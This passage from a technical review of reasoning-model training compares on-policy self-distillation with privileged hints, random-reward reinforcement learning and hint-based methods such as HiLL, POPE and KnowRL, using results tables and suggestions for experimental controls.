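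In the self-distillation study, Kim and colleagues also tested whether losing the ten uncertainty words lowers accuracy. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalized it whenever it wrote one of them, even in a correct attempt. Its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is the most direct evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm. A control that penalized equally common words unrelated to doubt would make it stronger, since penalizing any ten common words might disrupt a model's writing. Other researchers have found that exempting correction words from self-distillation changes little, so losing the words may be more a symptom of the harm than a cause.

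The value of doubt also seems to depend on how varied the problems are. SDPO did well on Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry questions, which come in only six main types. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On new competition problems, the models trained with SDPO on the smallest sets did worst, and even the model trained on the full set scored below its starting point. Short, confident reasoning may be enough only for familiar kinds of questions.

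### The same teacher, with and without the solution

The experiments described so far don't show whether the harm comes from giving the teacher the solution or from distillation itself. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They first trained five thinking models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the full reference solution in the teacher's context. They tested each model on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 38,912 tokens per attempt.

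| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −6.4 (−9.5 to −3.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −5.7 (−8.8 to −2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.8 (−9.0 to −2.8) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −3.7 (−6.5 to −1.0) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −0.8 (−2.8 to 1.1) |

The researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds, and all 15 runs ended below the starting point. The drop for OLMo, the only model from outside the Qwen family, was small enough to be due to chance.

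They then used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B. When the larger model saw only the problem, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When it also saw the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. The two trained students differed by 4.2 points (confidence interval 1.9 to 6.5). This is the clearest evidence for the critics, because only the teacher's context changed. Stopping training attempts at 4,096 tokens might have taught the models to think too briefly, but that does not explain the drop, because the student whose teacher saw only the problem had the same limit and did not get worse.

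The measured harm depended on how long the models could think. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models in the main experiment did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they lost this advantage or fell behind, and their answers were about 20% shorter on average. A developer who tested only with short limits could wrongly conclude that self-distillation had improved the model.

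The harm also grew with how much of the solution the teacher saw. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the student models gained less at short limits and stayed closer to their original accuracy at long ones. When it saw the full solution, the teacher wrote short responses and was usually right. The students learned to write short responses too, but did not become as accurate.

### Fewer branching points

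Kaur and colleagues looked for an explanation at branching points, where several plausible continuations may lead to different lines of reasoning. They counted a position as a branching point if the teacher gave its most likely next token a probability below 25%. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of branching points fell from about 8.3% without a solution to 3.5% with a full one. For an instruction-tuned model, which answers more directly, the share stayed near 6%.

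These shares describe the teacher's predictions on fixed attempts, so they indicate what training pushes the student toward. In one attempt that ended with the right answer, the informed teacher assigned a probability more than 300,000 times lower than the student's to a "but" that began a reconsideration.

The effect on the trained students was much milder. Across the five thinking models, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, words for backtracking from 6.45 to 6.29, and words for hedging from 3.79 to 3.62. The average answer shrank from 19,395 tokens to 15,391. Total deliberation therefore fell mostly because answers were shorter, and only partly because these words became less frequent. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that fewer branching points caused the loss of accuracy.

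### When average success hides a loss of variety

Self-distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions while raising its average score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies training in which the teacher is given a correct solution drawn at random from the student's own successful attempts. Common solutions are more likely to be drawn, and the teacher favors attempts that resemble the one it is given, so training makes common solutions even more common.

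Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, solves it by geometry 20% of the time, and fails the other 20%. Three-quarters of the correct examples will then use algebra.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Teacher shown algebra | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Teacher shown geometry | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Student after training | 73% | 16% | 11% |

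The last row is the closest match to the two teachers under reverse KL divergence, with each teacher weighted by how often it appears. Average success rises from 80% to 89%, but algebra goes from three times as common as geometry to 4.5 times as common. The next round draws more algebra examples, so the gap keeps growing. Outcome rewards are the same for both methods. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that the best policy under a standard form of reinforcement learning would keep the original three-to-one ratio, although in practice this kind of training can also reduce variety.

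Researchers tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs that had both short and long routes to the target. The self-distilled model had a good average success rate on graphs like those in training. On a harder set, in which they had broken some of the routes, it solved none of the problems, while models trained with GRPO could still find other routes.

On science questions, too, self-distillation gave a higher average success rate than GRPO, but further attempts solved few additional problems. Robert and Qader cite Nicolicioiu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, in which average success was 73.4% with self-distillation and 71.9% with GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) was 78.5% with self-distillation and 83.6% with GRPO. The self-distilled model also had higher entropy than the GRPO model, so high entropy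 can reflect varied wording rather than varied strategies.

### Which models lose, and what they lose

If self-distillation harms models by suppressing deliberation, it should harm instruction-tuned models less, because they deliberate less. Some of Kaur and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In one experiment, self-distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 44.0% to 48.0% but lowered that of Qwen3-4B in thinking mode from 61.1% to 56.0%. In another, they turned thinking off during training and back on for the test, and Qwen3-4B kept almost all of its accuracy.

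Thinking models seem to be at greater risk, but the type of model doesn't determine the outcome. Kaur and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models and two thinking models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Both instruction-tuned models improved by 0.6 points on average, which could be due to chance. They improved at Countdown but not, on average, at competition mathematics. The only average change clearly different from zero was a gain of 1.6 points for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a thinking model. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO lowered the accuracy of an instruction-tuned OLMo model.

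It is also unclear whether the harmed students have come to depend on missing help. If a student depends on a hint, its performance should recover when it gets the hint back. These experiments mostly tested trained students without the solution, so they can't show whether providing it would restore their performance.

A model can also learn to deliberate less without ever having a solution to rely on, as in the experiment that penalized uncertainty words. Kaur and colleagues produced a similar effect in Qwen3-8B with a teacher that had an instruction to be concise but no solution. The student's answers became shorter, and its accuracy improved at short length limits but fell below the original model's at long ones. Giving the teacher full solutions shortened answers more, so solutions may do additional harm, but some of the damage seems to come from discouraging long reasoning by any means.

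A model that has stopped checking its work may recover if training encourages it to check again. In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues report that about 800 examples are enough to instill or suppress the habit of expressing doubt. But this kind of training will not repair a model that needs a fact it can't work out.

One of Kaur and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the underlying ability can survive. The student whose larger teacher saw the solution was less reliable on each attempt than the student whose teacher didn't see it, but it solved about as many of the 90 problems at least once in 16 attempts (61 versus 62). Its answers were also slightly more varied. Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead found a narrowing, in which average success held up but variety fell.

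Most of this evidence concerns teachers that see a complete solution and correct a whole attempt. A short reminder applied to one turn, as in Composer 2.5's training, is unlikely to make the teacher discourage checking elsewhere in the attempt. Kaur and colleagues suggest such training may be viable in Composer 2.5's case, because showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm in their experiments than showing it a full solution. But they did not test hints about a single step, which are a different kind of help from a final answer.

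## The case that correction mostly draws out existing ability

A third view is that much of the measured gain from step-by-step correction comes from the training procedure, which gets the model to use abilities it already had. If so, much of the gain would also appear with no hint or with a wrong one. This view differs from the arguments for and against correction, which both depend on the student learning something from the teacher's extra information.

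The idea is easiest to see in Qwen3 models, which most of these experiments use. Their thinking mode can be turned on or off. With thinking off, the model answers more directly, though it may still show some steps. Many self-distillation experiments turn thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, so the teacher has an advantage even when it is given only the problem.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way without reference solutions. With thinking off, its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 19.3% to 50.5%. But the untrained model already scored 62.5% on the same problems with thinking on, so training had made part of an existing ability available with thinking off.

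### Gains with no hint or a wrong one

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) measures how much hints add to this kind of training. Its dataset, AMPLE-MATH, has 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six forms of help that range from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. All six give the same final answer, so differences in their effects reflect the explanation. In one control, the teacher received only the problem, and in the other, it received the answer to a different problem.

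The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the problems, with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. They then tested it on 384 new problems, without help and with thinking on. The untrained model scored 80.2%.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | +1.80 (0.20 to 3.47) |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | +1.67 (0.07 to 3.32) |
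| The correct answer | 13 | +2.41 (0.86 to 3.99) |
| The central idea | 76 | +2.15 (0.26 to 4.04) |
| The key steps | 284 | +2.80 (0.72 to 4.88) |
| A polished solution | 526 | +3.10 (1.54 to 4.73) |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | +2.54 (0.71 to 4.43) |
| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | +2.38 (0.91 to 3.86) |

Training without a hint produced more than half of the largest gain, and giving a wrong answer as the hint worked about as well as giving none. Training with the polished solution scored 1.30 points higher than training without a hint (interval 0.20 to 2.41). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because Zhang and colleagues compared six forms of help and the difference is no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for making six comparisons. On 90 competition problems, training without a hint raised accuracy by about 4.1 points, and no form of help did clearly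 better.

Hints mattered more for SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 training steps, the model trained with full traces scored 2.0 points higher than the model trained without hints (interval 0.8 to 3.2), but it scored 10.6 points lower when both were tested with thinking off. By step 100, every version had fallen below the untrained model, by 2.2 points with full traces and 5.3 points without hints.

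### How short answers can improve long reasoning

Training on short answers, with thinking off, improves a model's performance with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because both modes use the same weights. Suppose the student has just added two totals in a short answer. The teacher, with thinking on, might give a higher probability than the student does to a next word that begins a check for double counting. Training changes the student's weights to make that word more likely, and the student uses the same weights when it writes a long trace.

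The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Training helped most on problems that the untrained model failed in all four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. Gains on these problems were 4.0 points without a hint and 7.0 with a polished solution. On problems the model usually solved directly, gains were under half a point, but its accuracy there was already 95% with thinking on, so it had little room to improve.

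The researchers also repeated the original self-distillation recipe of Zhao and colleagues and tested the resulting model on the 90 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 10 points on problems the untrained model had solved in some of 12 attempts, but by only 0.6 points on those it had never solved. The model became more reliable within a narrower range of problems. Its most common answer was right on seven more problems than before, but the number it solved at least once in 12 attempts fell by seven.

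However, shared weights don't fully explain why the model improves with thinking on. The teacher is the same model before this training, with thinking on, so a student that copied it perfectly should only match it. Training may make good habits more consistent, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly.

They did test having the student also train with thinking on. At step 50, Qwen's average accuracy across three forms of help was 76.0%, compared with 83.6% after training on short answers. SmolLM3 scored 78.0% with thinking on and 84.8% after training on short answers, against 82.2% before training. With the same hints, accuracy rose after training on short answers but fell after training with thinking on, in line with the losses that Kaur and colleagues found in thinking models.

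The third view could explain the reversal. If teacher and student are the same model in the same mode, a teacher without a hint makes the same predictions as the student at first, so the hint is the only initial source of training signal. In these experiments, training on that signal did harm. But thinking mode may not be the only cause, because the long attempts differed in other ways too. Qwen's ran to as many as 20,764 tokens, and training corrected only the first 1,024.

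### Sparing the words of doubt

According to the dependence account, a teacher with the solution discourages words such as "wait" and "check," and the student stops checking its work. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the teacher made these words less likely, but it did so on both short and long attempts, and training on short attempts improved accuracy. So making these words less likely can't by itself explain why one kind of training helps and the other harms.

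They then removed or reduced the training signal wherever the student had written one of eleven such words. The trained model's use of the words changed by about 1% or less, and its accuracy did not improve. A model can presumably still learn to write more confidently from the other words in an attempt, so removing or reducing the signal on these eleven has little effect.

This weakens the claim that the harm comes from penalizing particular words, but a broader loss of deliberation could still be the cause. The researchers ran the test on short attempts, where there was no loss of accuracy to prevent. Kim and colleagues did lower accuracy by penalizing uncertainty words directly, but that penalty was strong enough to change how the model wrote.

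### Solutions to other problems

If the student learns from the content of a solution, replacing that solution with one to another problem should remove the benefit. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tried this with three Qwen3 models in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*. The experiments below used the 4-billion-parameter model, with thinking off for both teacher and student. The scores are averages over three sets of 30 competition problems.

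| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| *Untrained model, for comparison* | 18.7% |
| The correct solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The correct final answer only | 15.3% |
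| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

A single flawed example worked at least as well as the correct solution, but not every text worked. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical example changes the teacher's predictions, perhaps through its style or structure, and that the student learns from this change.

The 0.8% in the last row is strange because a teacher with no extra text should start out identical to the student and teach it nothing. One possible cause is the cap of one millionth on how much each token can add to the measured gap. Tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does reach this cap almost at once and stop affecting training. The cap does not limit tokens whose probability is already too high in the student, so training can keep raising it, and small accidental differences can grow. If so, some of the other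 results in the table may also be due more to the cap than to the text. Ichihara and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and they trained each version only once.

Shrestha and Tessier also found that training with another problem's solution could work better than training with the correct one. With thinking off for both teacher and student, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.6% on four mathematics tests after training with other problems' solutions, and 59.5% after training with the correct ones. But in some experiments where the teacher had thinking on, correct solutions helped, raising a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 48.5% to 57.5%. On science questions, removing the correct solution did not hurt that model, and it improved a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues found that training with unrelated solutions led to scores about 2 points lower than training with relevant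 ones. The content of the solution can therefore matter, but the findings are inconsistent about when it does.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined where the solution's content gets lost. They gave the teacher problems it had failed to solve in 12 attempts. On new attempts, it solved 0% to 3% of them without the solution, depending on its size, and 41% to 64% with it. But when asked whether partial attempts were correct so far, it recognized only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, even with the solution. A teacher that can use a solution to reach the answer may still be poor at judging steps it did not write.

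Their training results suggest the same. When the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, students scored higher with teachers that saw only the problem than with teachers that had the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion. At 1.7 billion, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage" because the gain comes from the difference between the model's thinking and non-thinking modes.

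The view has less support outside mathematics. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of help on three agent benchmarks. Observations from the environment and strategies that addressed the agent's mistakes often improved learning, though less consistently in thinking models. This makes sense, since a model can in principle work out a mathematical answer from the problem but not what a tool will return.

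### Learning from random rewards

Reinforcement learning with random rewards is a more extreme test of whether training teaches anything new, because the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models trained this way still improved at mathematics.

One explanation is that the models had memorized test problems and that training made them more likely to recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for this explanation. In its experiments, rewarding incorrect answers substantially improved Qwen3-8B's scores across six benchmarks but did not improve those of comparable Llama and OLMo models.

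Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems and in an OLMo model. They further trained versions of the OLMo model saved at different stages of its original training. The earliest versions barely improved even when the rewards were correct. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only after the model had begun a final stage of training on more selective data, and then only in some runs.

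The researchers also trained two of these versions on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the attempts, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Only the starting model differed, so the larger gains must reflect something the later version already had, which Mao and colleagues call dormant capability. If random rewards can draw it out, a gain after training with hints doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the hints.

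### More reliable or more capable

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning with correct rewards does more than draw out existing ability. Yang Yue and colleagues found that models without this training catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts at each problem. They concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued the same year that longer training extends what a model can solve.

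*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), whose team was separate from the AMPLE-MATH study's, shows how small the changes can be. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright," as the trained one did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

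The trained model's advantage came largely from choosing the right word at the right point, so it may have learned more than a few verbal habits. When the researchers forced the untrained model to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its accuracy fell to 4.5%.

With 256 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models each solved about 61% of the problems at least once, which supports Yue and colleagues' argument. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone. The trained model's choices therefore helped on more problems than its own score suggests, though this doesn't prove that they created new abilities.

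Counting success over many attempts can also overstate ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some of the untrained model's late successes may be lucky guesses, and its answers were more varied than the trained model's, which gave it more chances to hit the right answer by luck.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order can extend the range of problems a model can solve, even though reinforcement learning gets no signal when every attempt fails. Step-level correction is another possible way to solve this problem. InT's higher pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts is some of the best evidence that correction can do more than make existing successes more frequent.

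### What a study has to rule out

A gain over the untrained model is therefore not enough to credit a hint. The following controls test the main alternatives.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same training with no hint | The training procedure produced the gain. |
| A hint of similar length and style from another problem | Any suitable text would have changed the teacher in the same way. |
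| Tests of the untrained model with thinking on and off | Training moved an ability from one mode to the other. |
| The same number of training steps for each method | One method stopped at a better moment. |
| Equal computing time | One method simply had more training. |
| Several training runs and many test problems | The difference is noise. |
| Recent problems and a second model family | The model remembered answers, or the effect is peculiar to Qwen. |

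Some of these alternatives have effects large enough to produce a publishable result. Zhang and colleagues tried correcting more of each long attempt and at first seemed to gain about 4 points. Most of that gain came from stopping at step 25 instead of step 50, and at equal steps the advantage was under one point. Comparisons at equal steps can also mislead, because Robert and Qader cite timings in which a step of self-distillation took almost twice as long as a step of GRPO. They also report that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the same untrained model's scores ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated tests, even on 120 problems.

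For corrections like Composer 2.5's, an equally long but irrelevant reminder at the same turn would be a better main control than training without a hint. If the teacher is the same model in the same mode, removing the reminder makes its predictions match the student's at first, so the student has nothing to learn from them and the control is too easy to beat. Yu and Gorlla tested a generic sentence, which is similar to an irrelevant reminder, but their experiment was too small to settle the question.

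## Whether gains survive without the hint and on new problems

The three views imply different results when a trainer removes the hint. If correction teaches reasoning, a model trained with hints should do better on new problems, without help, than a model trained without them. If it teaches dependence, much of the gain should disappear without the hint. If it mostly draws out existing ability, the gain should survive, but training without hints should produce most of the same gain.

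Dependence is the most obvious risk when the hint is part of the student's own input. Some methods put the hint in the student's prompt, or have the student continue from a partial solution, so that GRPO has at least a few successful attempts on problems the student would otherwise always fail.

### Rewarding hints that the model could do without

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model, the hinter, to write hints that help the student without making it dependent on them. Their method, HiLL, works as follows:

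1. The student attempts a problem eight times without help. HiLL steps in only if all eight attempts fail.
2. The hinter reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. It loses reward for any hint that gives away the answer.
3. The student attempts the problem eight times with each hint.
4. Each hint gets a score for producing a mix of successes and failures, which GRPO needs, and for producing successes that would still be likely without the hint.
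5. The student trains on its attempts with the best hint, and the hinter trains on the scores.

Suppose a student gets stuck because it fails to factor x² − 5x + 6. The hint "Try factoring" suggests a method the student might have found by itself. "This equals (x − 2)(x − 3)" gives it the factorization, so success with that hint is less likely to lead to success without it.

Hint reliance measures this difference. For one successful attempt, it is the natural logarithm of the attempt's probability with the hint in the prompt, minus the natural logarithm of its probability without the hint. A reliance of 0 means the hint doesn't change the attempt's probability. A reliance of 1 means the hint makes the attempt about 2.7 times as likely, and a reliance of 4 means about 55 times. A hint's reliance is the average over all successful attempts made with it.

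Xia and colleagues use this quantity to derive a minimum for how often the student succeeds without the hint. The probability of any particular correct attempt is the success rate multiplied by that attempt's share of all correct attempts, and this holds with or without the hint. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore splits into one part for the success rates and one for the shares. Averaged over successful hinted attempts, the second part is a KL divergence:

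hint reliance = ln(hinted success / unhinted success) + KL divergence

A KL divergence is never negative, so reliance is at least as large as the first term. Rearranging gives the bound:

unhinted success ≥ hinted success × e^(−hint reliance)

If the student succeeds half the time with a hint and the reliance is 1, the student must succeed at least about 18% of the time without the hint (0.5 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.18). If the reliance is 4, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.9%.

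Both success rates are for the same model weights, so the bound doesn't show how much training on hinted attempts will improve the student. The bound is also strongest where the student needs the hint least. A student with an unhinted success rate of 0.18 would fail all eight attempts only about 20% of the time, so it can already solve the problem occasionally. Training on such problems is closer to drawing out an existing ability than to teaching a new one. But high reliance doesn't prove that the student will fail without the hint, since the hint may have led it to a different correct method.

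In training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the attempt, which weakens its connection to the bound, since the bound depends on total reliance. In a 1,000-token solution, a reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 10. If the success rate with the hint were 0.5, the bound would guarantee a rate of only about 0.00002 without it, but the hint's score would fall by just 3%.

They compared HiLL with GRPO and with two other ways of giving hints after a failed group of attempts. Scaf-GRPO uses hints from an external model, while in SAGE, the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes its own hints from a reference solution. The table gives average accuracy without hints on six mathematics tests and on two broader tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

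| Training | Llama 3B, mathematics | Llama 3B, broader tests | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL, ignoring reliance | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

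HiLL did best on average for both models, so its gains don't depend on having a hint at test time. Hints did not always help. Scaf-GRPO's mathematics averages were slightly below GRPO's. HiLL's advantage over GRPO, about 3 points in mathematics, may partly reflect extra computation, because its training steps took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long. The GRPO scores also come from the earlier SAGE experiments.

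Comparing the last two rows gives the cleanest test of hint reliance. Including reliance in the hinter's score added 0.9 points in mathematics for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Reliance stayed low during training when the score included it, but climbed steadily when the score left it out. This matches the theory's prediction, but the differences in accuracy are small and have no confidence intervals.

The hinter's reward also favored shorter hints with less algebra. For one geometry problem, HiLL's hint used 18 words to suggest introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The version that didn't account for reliance used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations. However, a short hint doesn't necessarily teach a method. The answer to another problem, the length of a trapezoid's shorter diagonal, is exactly 25, and HiLL's hint described it as "just above 25." Such a hint could still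 have low reliance per token, because a leaked number affects only a few tokens in a long solution.

### How guided attempts could help unguided ones

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the student more help than a general suggestion. They put the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt and asked the student to continue it. They used this method on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest that let the model succeed once. Half of the training prompts for these problems included the opening. Training never rewarded the student for reproducing the opening.

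Qu and colleagues use the idea of stitching to explain why practice at finishing a solution helps a student model that has to start one. Without guidance, the student rarely reaches a point in a hard problem from which it could learn to finish, and when it does, it usually fails to finish. Guided attempts begin at such a point and teach the student to finish from there. An unguided attempt then only has to get close to that point. Checking and restating earlier steps also helps, because it takes the guided student back through steps that an unguided student is likely to reach.

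To test this, they told the student to use the opening without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. This improved its results on guided problems and worsened them on unguided ones. The result fits their explanation, but there may be a simpler one. When a student restates the opening's ideas in its own words and the attempt succeeds, training makes those words more likely. The student may then produce the same ideas without the opening. Under either explanation, the instruction made the opening easier to use but left the student more dependent on it.

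The next table gives the models' average accuracy without guidance. The 256 hard problems are the ones used in training, while AIME and HMMT are new.

| Training problems | Guidance in training | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | No | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard | Yes | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easier | No | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
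| Hard and 256 easier | Yes | 14.3% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | No | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | Yes | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Guidance helped most when the training set also contained many easier problems. Without guidance, the model kept improving on problems it could already solve, but its success rate on the hard problems fell from 13.6% to 2.2%. With guidance, that rate stayed at 14.0%.

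The benefit on new problems was smaller. With the largest training set, guidance added 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT, which is usually the harder test. It had a larger effect on the range of problems the model could solve, raising pass@16 on HMMT from 60.1% to 70.4%. This suggests that hints do more than make existing successes more frequent. But HMMT has few problems, and Qu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores.

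### The smallest sufficient hint

If too much help encourages dependence, a trainer might look for the least help that works. In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that lengthening a partial solution usually did little for accuracy until the solution included a key passage. Accuracy then jumped, and further text added little. They therefore split the help into "knowledge points," each stating one mathematical principle, and searched for the smallest useful set for each problem.

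A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, extracted the points from a correct solution and checked that they didn't give the answer away. There were about six for a typical training problem. Testing every combination would take too long, so the search narrows the choices:

1. Measure the student's accuracy with all the points, with none, and with each point left out in turn.
2. Discard the points whose removal helps most.
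3. Test every combination of the other points whose removal does no harm.
4. Keep the combination with the highest accuracy.

The third step exists because points can depend on each other. A student may manage when either of two points is removed but fail when both are. Yu and colleagues report that in roughly 40% to 60% of cases, removing several apparently useless points together gave lower accuracy than removing them one at a time. Chance alone could produce a figure near 50%, so this is weak evidence that such interactions are common.

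On the training problems, the untrained model scored 22.4% with no points in its prompt, 26.9% with all of them and 33.5% with the selected ones, which averaged 3.6 per problem. The last figure is probably inflated because it comes from picking the best of many noisy measurements, but more help was clearly not always better. The researchers then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the selected points in its prompt for harder problems and no hints for easy ones.

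| | Without hints | With selected hints | Benefit of hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks, before training | 60.5% | 63.6% | 3.2 points |
| Eight benchmarks, after training | 70.1% | 74.2% | 4.1 points |
| Training problems, before training | 22.4% | 33.5% | 11.1 points |
| Training problems, after training | 64.3% | 77.0% | 12.7 points |

Most of the improvement remained without hints, which rules out strong dependence on them. The trained model also benefited slightly more from hints than it had before training, so training seems to have improved both its unaided problem solving and its use of hints. Benchmark scores with hints don't fairly measure ability, because the hints came from correct solutions to the test problems.

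It is less clear how much the hints contributed. Yu and colleagues do not report training the same model on the same problems without hints. The nearest comparison is JustRL, a model of the same size trained with a simpler reinforcement learning recipe, which scored 68.6% without hints. If the two models are comparable, the hints account for at most one or two points of the nearly 10-point gain.

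Hints made a much larger difference in *H2R*, a small study by Tu, Li and Wen (2026). Their problems have three parts, each building on the last, and the hints are solutions to the first two parts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 105 problems, with hints in the prompt throughout training, and tested it without hints on the third part of new problems. Its accuracy was 34.8% after training with hints written by another model and 41.3% with hints written by experts, compared with 19.6% after GRPO without hints. The untrained model reached only about 30% even with expert hints in its prompt.

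The same model also improved on other tests. On AIME 2024 it scored 22.0% after training with model-written hints, compared with 15.0% after GRPO. But unlike GRPO, the hint method also rewarded correct answers for the quality of their reasoning, as judged by another model, and some of the gain may come from that reward. The difference between expert and model-written hints is easier to interpret because both versions used the same reward.

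### Fading the help during training

People often learn more from worked examples when a teacher gradually removes the help. Several methods apply a similar idea to models through a reverse curriculum, which shows most of a solution at first and hides more of it as training goes on. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it sees the first nine steps, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, it can practice the last two, and so on back to the beginning.

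Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reverse curriculum on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Training began near the end of a correct solution and moved to earlier starting points in stages. Across eight reasoning tasks, this averaged 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier starting point, perhaps because the model had learned simple patterns that worked only near the end of a solution. Using all the starting points at once raised the average to 65.6%. Removing the longest exercises from this mixture did the most harm, while removing the shortest made little difference. The benefit therefore came from training on a variety of starting points that included hard ones, and withdrawing help gradually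 added nothing.

One drawback of a fixed schedule is that it removes help from every problem at the same rate. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which adjusts the help to the model's success on each problem. Suppose AdaBack shows 60% of a solution. If the model does well enough from there, AdaBack next shows a random share between 0% and 60%. Otherwise, it shows more than 60%. Occasionally it shows none of the solution, so the model also practices without help.

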